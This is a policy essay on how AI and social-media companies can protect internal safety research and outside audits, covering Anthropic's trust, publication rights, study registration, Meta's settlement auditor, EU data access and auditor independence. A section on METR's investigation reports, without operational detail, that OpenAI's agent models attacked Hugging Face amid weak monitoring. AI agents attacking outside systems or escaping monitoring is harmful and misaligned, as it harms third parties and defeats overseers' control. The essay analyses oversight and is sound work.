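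If tests show that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the two executives can approve the release themselves, provided they conclude that filters block nearly all of that help. They need the trust's consent if they admit that the danger remains high but argue that a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Company staff draft the assessment, so management has considerable influence over which argument it contains.

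The trustees' independence depends partly on whether they hope to work for Anthropic later, since that would give them a reason to be lenient with the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee. A rule against hiring trustees for two years after they leave would remove most of the incentive.

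Outside shareholders have little power to make the trust carry out its duties. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, they can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, such a stake could cost around $150 billion if voting power is proportional to share value.

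There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the company's six-week training delay himself. The trust does write the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree in public.

### Reporting a breach of the safety policy

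Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a director. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

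This channel can protect the research itself because the policy covers how Anthropic must study danger. The company must put "significant effort" into investigating risks and sharing what it finds. It must also publish a Risk Report with its test results every three to six months, and show the full text to at least 200 employees. A researcher whose worrying result is left out can report a breach, and some of those employees may notice the gap too. Before July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group to protect highly sensitive information, which is a fair reason, but fewer people can now spot an omission.

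Executives can weaken the channel by changing the policy it enforces. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 internal review that found several small shortfalls, including a set of tests finished three days late. The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. That explanation may well be true, but the change shows that a company can easily relax a rule it has just broken.

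The August 2026 Risk Report is better evidence that compulsory reporting can reveal bad news. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded its own verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It is unclear whether an employee's report exposed the lapse, and an effective reporting channel should have exposed it much sooner.

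### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget sets aside money, staff or computing power that managers can't take back to meet a deadline. It protects data collection and analysis, and also the choice of question if researchers decide how to spend it. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team failed partly because managers controlled the chips and nobody had defined the team's share. A better pledge would specify a number of hours per quarter on a particular chip, let the team book them without approval, and require a board vote to reduce them. Executives could still avoid the commitment by closing the team.

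Anthropic commits to goals rather than to an allocation of chips. It publishes a roadmap of safety work, which it hopes will be a "forcing function" for projects that compete with commercial priorities. In April 2026 it reported meeting two goals, launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check a goal more easily than an allocation of chips. But executives choose the goals, and launching a project is much easier than giving it enough chips for two years.

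### A right to publish

Through their dealings with drug companies, universities learned the value of a written right to publish. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, had signed a contract that forbade her to publish without the sponsor's consent. She found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as the sponsor's. The sponsor attacked her methods, and she withdrew her paper in January 1995, shortly before the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was due to print it. The journal published it in 1997.

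By 2005, most medical schools refused to let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed administrators at 107 schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, and more than 85% said they would not accept such terms. Drug companies kept paying for trials, so a company can accept researchers' right to publish without its control. But a university has more bargaining power than an employee, and no large technology company is known to give its own researchers this right. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop employees from raising safety concerns. That lets a researcher say in public that a release was unsafe, but it does not entitle her to publish the test behind her opinion.

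A workable clause would give the company 30 days to review a paper. Reviewers could remove personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, giving a written reason for each cut. They could also comment on accuracy, but the researcher would decide how to respond. If the company did not reply in time, the researcher could publish. A board committee would settle disputes within two weeks.

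Thirty days may be too short when a paper describes an unfixed flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. In the team's first five years, makers fixed about 96% of the flaws in time. A deadline evidently gets companies to act, although a flaw in a model's behaviour may take longer to fix than one in ordinary code.

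A right to publish protects the writing and publication of a study, but it gives nervous managers more reason to refuse to approve the next one. They could also keep the researcher on staff but move her to subjects that pose little risk to the company.

### A lawyer for the researcher

The lawyers who advised Meta's researchers represented Meta. A researcher's own lawyer would owe loyalty to her and keep her questions confidential from the company. The company could still pay the lawyer under the American Bar Association's model rules, provided the researcher agrees and the company does not interfere. Companies often hire separate lawyers for executives under investigation. Giving 50 researchers four hours of legal advice each per year, at $900 an hour, would cost $180,000 a year.

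A researcher's own lawyer could help her whenever company lawyers intervene. If they told her to drop survey questions about distress, she could find out whether the law required it or Meta merely preferred it. She could also ask whether an order to delete an interview was lawful, and whom she could safely tell. But her lawyer can't overrule a manager, and may well advise her to keep quiet because that is safest for her. Dong withdrew her paper after the university's lawyers told her she would have to defend herself if the company sued. Researchers therefore need someone to pay for their defence as well as advice. There seems to be no study of whether either changes what they report.

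A smaller change would be for a company to separate the lawyers who advise on research from those who defend the company in court. Cayce Savage waited months for a lawyer to find a way for her to interview children. A lawyer whose only job was to make studies lawful would have had more reason to find a way.

### Registering studies in advance

These arrangements help little if managers can deny that anyone proposed a study. Advance registration creates a dated record, before researchers have any data, of what they plan to measure. The evidence for this practice comes mostly from medicine.

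*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute between 1970 and 2012 and costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). The government's public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and the researchers in the later trials had all declared their main outcome in advance.

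Registration could have this effect because it stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one (1 − 0.975²⁰). The later trials are weak evidence that researchers had been choosing outcomes this way. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If researchers had been free to make those measures the main outcome, about half the later trials would have looked successful, not far below the earlier 57%.

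Registration was not the only thing that changed between the two periods Kaplan and Irvin compared. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Journals also tightened their reporting standards, and registration became compulsory in stages, with major journals requiring it from 2005 and federal law extending the requirement in 2007. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding did not predict a positive result. Registration probably explains part of the fall in positive results, but how much can't be determined from 55 trials.

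A register can also reveal unpublished studies, which is closer to the problem at technology companies. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials with the journals. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared successful, while the agency considered 51% of all the trials positive.

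Registration needs enforcement too. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,200 trials that had to post results under US law and found that only 41% had done so within the one-year deadline. The government could have fined the sponsors of the late trials but had not.

Heart researchers usually hoped to find an effect, whereas a company that studies its own product usually hopes to find no harm. Registration could therefore make findings of harm more common at a technology company. If its researchers registered anxiety as their main outcome, managers could not quietly replace it with overall satisfaction. Registration would also constrain the researchers. Facebook's team, for example, could not have decided after the survey which teenagers to leave out of its chart on suicidal thoughts without readers noticing.

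A register of internal safety studies should record each study from the proposal stage, because lawyers and managers can stop a study before it has a protocol. An outside registrar would hold the entries so that nobody at the company could alter them. The table shows what the register might record for a study of whether night-time notifications disturb teenagers' sleep.

| Entry | When the company files it | Who can read it |
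|---|---|---|
| Proposal: do notifications reduce sleep? | When the researcher submits it | Registrar at once, public after a year |
| Plan: 4,000 teenagers, main outcome hours slept | Before collecting data | Registrar at once, public with the result |
| Refusal or change, with the reason and who decided | Within 14 days | Registrar at once, public after a year |
| Result for the main outcome | Within six months of the last data | Public |
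| Interviews and individual answers | Never | The company's researchers |

Privacy is the easier problem, because the register needs no information about individuals. Researchers could report totals, leave out any group of fewer than ten people, and describe a serious incident, such as the one the German teenager reported to Meta, without naming the person or place.

Public entries for studies that involve trade secrets should be delayed. ClinicalTrials.gov already withholds the public entry for some trials of medical devices until regulators clear the device. A technology company could similarly keep an entry sealed until it launched the product, with a limit of perhaps 18 months so that studies of abandoned products did not stay hidden forever. For a test of whether a model can help make a virus, the public entry would give the threshold and whether the model crossed it, but leave out the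 questions and answers.

AI developers run too many automated tests to register each one. They could register those that inform a decision to release a model or to use it widely inside the company, and keep automatic logs of the rest. Much of the best safety research starts with unexpected results, so researchers should also remain free to explore them, as long as they label that work as unplanned.

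Companies will rightly object that a register tells plaintiffs exactly what to ask for. In the earlier example of a study worth $15 million to the company, the expected damages were $10 million. If registration doubled the chance of the results surfacing in court, the expected damages would rise to $20 million and the company would drop the study. A voluntary register could therefore reduce research at the companies honest enough to join. A compulsory register that also recorded refused proposals would show when a company dropped a study, though managers could still discourage researchers from proposing one. The practical work of registration is less of an obstacle, since the academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta registered their analysis plans in advance.

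### Which stages each arrangement protects

The ratings assume each arrangement works as designed. "Strong" means managers could interfere at that stage only by openly breaking a rule, and "some" means a researcher would have a way to object or leave a record.

| Arrangement | Choosing the question | Collecting data | Analysis | Writing up | Circulating | Publishing or acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
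| Reporting line to the board | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| OpenAI's safety committee | None | Some | None | None | Some | Strong for releases, none for publication |
| Anthropic's trust | None | None | None | None | Some | Some |
| Anthropic's breach reports | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Fixed budget | Some | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |
| Right to publish | None | None | Some | Strong | Some | Strong for publication, none for releases |
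| Researcher's own lawyer | Some | Some | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Compulsory register | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong for the main result, none for releases |

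## Research and audits outside the company's control

Executives can weaken most internal protections for research by changing the company's rules. Outside researchers and auditors are harder to overrule, but they may still depend on the company for data, money or permission to publish. The table compares four arrangements: the auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, the academic studies of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, researchers' right to data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and METR's investigation at OpenAI.

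| | Meta's auditor | Election studies | Digital Services Act | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The settlement limits it to Meta's compliance | The academics, within limits set by Meta | The researcher, if it concerns serious risks in the EU | The evaluators, within an agreed scope |
| Who holds the data? | Meta | Meta | The platform | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Probably Meta | Meta paid for the surveys but not for the academics' time | The researcher's own funders | Not OpenAI |
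| Who may publish? | The public gets summaries | The academics | The researcher, who must publish | The evaluators, after OpenAI's redactions |
| What may the company withhold? | Privileged material | Raw data, and anything it refuses on privacy or legal grounds | Only what the regulator lets it withhold | Any non-public information except the terms of the work |

### Meta's auditor

Meta and the states filed their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) on 26 August, in the second week of the trial over harm to teenagers. The judge, who had to decide whether the deal was lawful and "fair, reasonable and equitable", approved it the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order, so Meta can't abandon the audit the way a company can drop a voluntary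 policy.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the audit of Meta's compliance with the settlement. A bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices chooses the auditor jointly with Meta, so either side can block a candidate it considers too aggressive or too friendly towards the company. The auditor can question staff, inspect systems and read raw data and internal communications where this is needed to check compliance, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

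This is far more access than outsiders had before, when they needed a lawsuit or a leak to see an internal message. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, and compliance can be high even if teenagers are no better off. For example, the auditor could find that Meta's new night-time block works on 98% of the accounts that Meta has identified as teenagers'. If many of those teenagers have opened a second account with an adult's birth date, they may be sleeping as badly as before. The auditor might catch this, because the settlement also sets accuracy targets for identifying users' ages, but it has no obvious mandate to find out whether Instagram still makes girls feel worse about their bodies. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the harm young people experience must be "independently measured". The audit terms don't provide for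 that.

Meta's auditor can see only non-privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A company that expects an auditor has even more reason to discuss awkward findings through its lawyers. The states could reduce this problem by asking Meta to give the auditor a log of what it withholds, as a company must in a lawsuit. The auditor would then at least notice if half the messages about a feature were missing.

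The public will see less than the government. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states seem to have to keep the full reports confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge whether the apps are safe enough. A summary stating that Meta had "substantially complied" would be nearly worthless, but one could still be useful if it gave the same few measurements every time, such as the share of teenagers' accounts on which the block failed.

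JURIST reports that most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that the auditor will assess compliance only for the next five. If both are right, most of the obligations will continue for several years after the audits end. The states could still investigate during those years and ask a court to act. Parents could not sue over a breach, because the settlement gives private parties no right to do so.

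*Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, although nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico won its case at trial, but its court order has weaker compliance terms. The settlement also forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). This strengthens the audit, because if Meta tells parents that a feature works and the auditor's data show that it doesn't, the states can return to the same court instead of starting a new fraud case.

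### The research foundation

Scientific American reports that the settlement also provides for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Unlike the auditor, the foundation could investigate whether the apps cause harm. Meta says it will share "consented user data" with the foundation, meaning data from people who have agreed to share it.

Asking for consent protects teenagers' privacy, but it can badly distort the results, because people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 teenagers struggle to control their use of Instagram. If 5% of them agree to share their data, compared with 15% of the other 80,000, the sample will contain 1,000 teenagers who struggle and 12,000 who don't. Researchers would then estimate that 7.7% of teenagers have the problem, when the true figure is 20%. Meta could help them correct such errors by providing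 anonymous totals for all teenagers, such as how many use the app after midnight, so that they could see which groups were under-represented.

The foundation would also have to trust Meta to prepare the data properly. Facebook made a serious mistake with the data for an earlier project, Social Science One. It had agreed in 2018 to give academics data on the links people shared, and it released the main dataset in 2020, much later than planned. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published. The company then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, mostly people whose political leanings it could not detect. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, which is plausible. By then, academics had been working with the faulty data for well over a year.

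Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook happened to publish something he could compare with the dataset. Meta's auditor could catch such errors more reliably by drawing a random sample from the company's own systems and checking it against what the foundation received. The foundation's independence will also depend on who appoints its directors, whether its funding is guaranteed for several years, and whether Meta can review its papers for anything beyond privacy.

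### The 2020 election studies

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside academics in the election project. Meta did not pay them. They published the first four papers in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

In one experiment with roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some participants' algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Two other experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

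These results suited Meta, which critics had accused of dividing the country, but that is no reason to think the academics distorted them. They had registered their plans in advance, and Michael Wagner, the project's observer, thought the work was rigorous, though he called it "independence by permission".

A later dispute showed how Meta's control of the product could still affect the results. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election to limit misinformation. Views of untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter, so for part of the study, participants who kept the usual feed saw less untrustworthy news than they normally would have.

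To see why this affects the comparison, suppose the normal algorithm shows people four untrustworthy posts in every 100, the emergency version shows three, and a chronological feed shows five. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm shows two fewer such posts per 100 than the chronological feed, when the usual difference is only one, so the algorithm would look twice as protective as it normally is. The finding about attitudes could also be misleading, because an algorithm that does no measurable damage with emergency measures in place might do some without them.

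The academics had a reasonable defence. They had assigned people to the feeds at random, so the experiment correctly measured the difference between the feeds as they were at the time, and they had not claimed the result would hold in every period. Some of the emergency measures were also public knowledge in 2020. But many readers took the paper as an assessment of Facebook's algorithm in general, and Bagchi and colleagues were right to warn them against that.

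Meta had good reason to fight misinformation during an election, and nothing suggests that it changed the feed to influence the study. But even when academics control an experiment's design, the company can change the product while the experiment is running. A better contract would require the company to give the academics a dated list of every change to the feed, and to let them extend the experiment if a change affected the comparison.

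A company can also withdraw access that it has granted. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on its apps. Meta offered a replacement, but fewer people could get access to it.

### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets a regulator, rather than the company, decide whether researchers can have access to the company's non-public data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request data to study the risks that these companies must assess each year, such as risks to children, or to find out whether a company's measures against those risks work. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also make their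 results free for the public to read.

The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, which for Meta, Google, TikTok and X is Ireland. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. A researcher whose request is disputed could therefore wait about five months before seeing any data.

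This process is slow, but the company can't refuse a request on the grounds that the result might embarrass it. The European Commission's examples of data that researchers may seek include the results of tests on new features. A researcher could ask Meta for the results of its tests of night-time notifications and check whether people who received fewer of them stopped using Instagram earlier. If Meta objected that the data would reveal a trade secret, the regulator could have the researcher work in a secure system where nobody can copy the raw records. It is less clear whether a researcher could demand the report that Meta's own staff wrote about those tests.

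The refusals so far mostly concern an older and simpler part of Article 40, which requires platforms to let researchers use data that is already public. In 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X for refusing to give it data on posts about the coming German election. A Berlin court first ordered X to provide the data, but X contested the order and the election passed before the case was over. In October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Meta disagreed, and TikTok said the demand conflicted with privacy law. In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It is too early to say how often companies will resist the newer right or how regulators will respond.

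The European right lets researchers request only data that the company already has, so they can't make it run an experiment or ask users a new question. If Meta's lawyers kept information about children under 13 out of surveys, as the company's former VR researchers allege, a European academic could not obtain it. The right covers online platforms and search engines, so it also does little for research on AI models before their release.

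### METR at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face, though no law required it to let anyone do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what its models had done, and unusually high usage limits so that they could analyse the data quickly. At ten minutes per record, three people would need about seven full working days to read a thousand records, so they could not have studied everything by hand.

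In a narrow investigation, Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions about the models' behaviour, concentrating on one week in July. They did not examine related incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Their findings therefore left out much of what a regulator would want to know about OpenAI's management. A month later, the public learned that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, which investigators studying the models' behaviour had no reason to uncover.

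OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They wrote that it had not. This is a clever arrangement because the company can keep information secret but can't hide that something important is missing. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers can't tell from the finished text how much the company influenced the emphasis.

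The terms were better than some that METR had accepted before. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the whole report. METR disclosed this requirement at the time. In November 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that it would offer outside assessors payment that did not depend on their findings, and would review their publications for confidential information and factual accuracy. These terms are sensible for routine tests, but they let OpenAI decide whom to invite, when, and what counts as confidential.

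Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". One reader disagreed in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticising OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, and a law forcing companies to accept such a body after serious incidents.

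The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for outside investigations of AI companies. After a plane crash, the board decides what to investigate and can compel people to produce evidence. The airline and the manufacturer may lend technical experts to the investigation, since they know the aircraft best, but they may not send lawyers to represent them. They can submit their own conclusions, but the board writes the report. An AI company could likewise contribute experts and submit its conclusions without editing the final report.

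METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which models clearly violate their developers' intentions and to submit the most serious for deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies kept such a log and used a fixed definition of "serious", they would no longer invite investigators only after an incident had become public.

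Evaluators also need company employees who will talk to them. About five weeks after the report, OpenAI dismissed two of the employees who had worked on the investigation. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, their successors may be more cautious about what they tell METR.

### Can a company's own auditor be independent?

METR refuses payment from companies but still depends on them for future access. Most auditors depend on companies for both access and money. Critics argue that this dependence will make auditors lenient, and financial auditing offers evidence for and against this claim.

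Enron's collapse in 2001 is the usual example of the risk when a company pays its own auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. A better comparison for Meta is its own history. After a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme every two years. It chose PricewaterhouseCoopers, which reported that the programme was working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion, gave itself the power to approve the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers said.

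In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie looked for a broader effect of payment on judgement than a single failure can show. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers and gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's, which still charged investors. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

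But in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned more from a client were no less willing to warn that it might fail. The researchers suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing a client.

A calculation can reconcile these findings. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a company, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 50%. The report would cost the auditor an expected $2 million in the next year. Suppose also that if the auditor softens the report, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out. A large firm that would then lose $30 million from other clients has an expected loss of $3 million, so it does better by being honest. A small firm with only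 $5 million of other work to lose has an expected loss of $500,000, so it gains by softening the report.

A handful of developers train the most capable AI models, so an auditor that offends one may lose a large part of its possible work. Outsiders would also find it hard to expose a report that an auditor had softened, because only the developer has the evidence.

### Choosing and paying auditors differently

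The best test of the remedies is an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but when the researchers had the plants measured again, they found that 59% did.

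For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of each one is unknown. Smokestack emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI model's tendency to deceive people. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors often report what their clients want, and that changing how they are assigned, paid and checked can largely prevent this.

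If a regulator assigned auditors to AI developers, the developers could no longer choose lenient ones. The regulator would need several qualified candidates for each job, but few organisations can yet test the most capable models. It would also have to exclude people who had recently worked for the developer or hoped to work there soon, which could shrink the list further. Until there are more auditors, the regulator could let a developer reject one candidate with a written reason, and the regulator would then assign another.

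With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their own auditors. The US board that inspects audit firms gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received about half its money from the US government and half from vehicle makers since 1980. Its own scientific committees choose and review the research. Meta's new foundation could copy this design, particularly if TikTok and YouTube joined, because no single company could then end a study by withholding its contribution.

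Fixed terms protect an auditor who has already started work. If the auditor in the calculation above had a five-year contract that the company could neither end early nor renew, the income it would lose from that client by writing a harsh report would fall from $2 million to nothing. A limit also stops an auditor from becoming too comfortable with the company. The Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to pay for a yearly audit, allows the same auditor for no more than ten consecutive years, forbids fees that depend on the result and restricts other work for the platform. The platforms still choose their auditors, though, so the auditors have reason to please them for much of that time. Changing auditors also has a drawback, because a new one may need a year to learn how a company's systems work.

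Auditors cannot do their job if the company withholds the evidence. Auditors assigned to a company need a legal right to see its test results, question its researchers in private and repeat a sample of the tests. They should also be able to publish their conclusions after removing details that would help an attacker, and a regulator should settle disputes over what to remove.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. If developers in Illinois hire their own auditors, as companies usually do under audit laws, the state will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois has until 2028 to build a list of qualified auditors and assign them itself, which may require amending the law. The auditors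 will also need to check more than whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, because a developer can easily pass that test by promising very little. They could ask which safety tests the developer's researchers proposed and managers refused, then repeat one or two of the completed tests that produced the most reassuring results.
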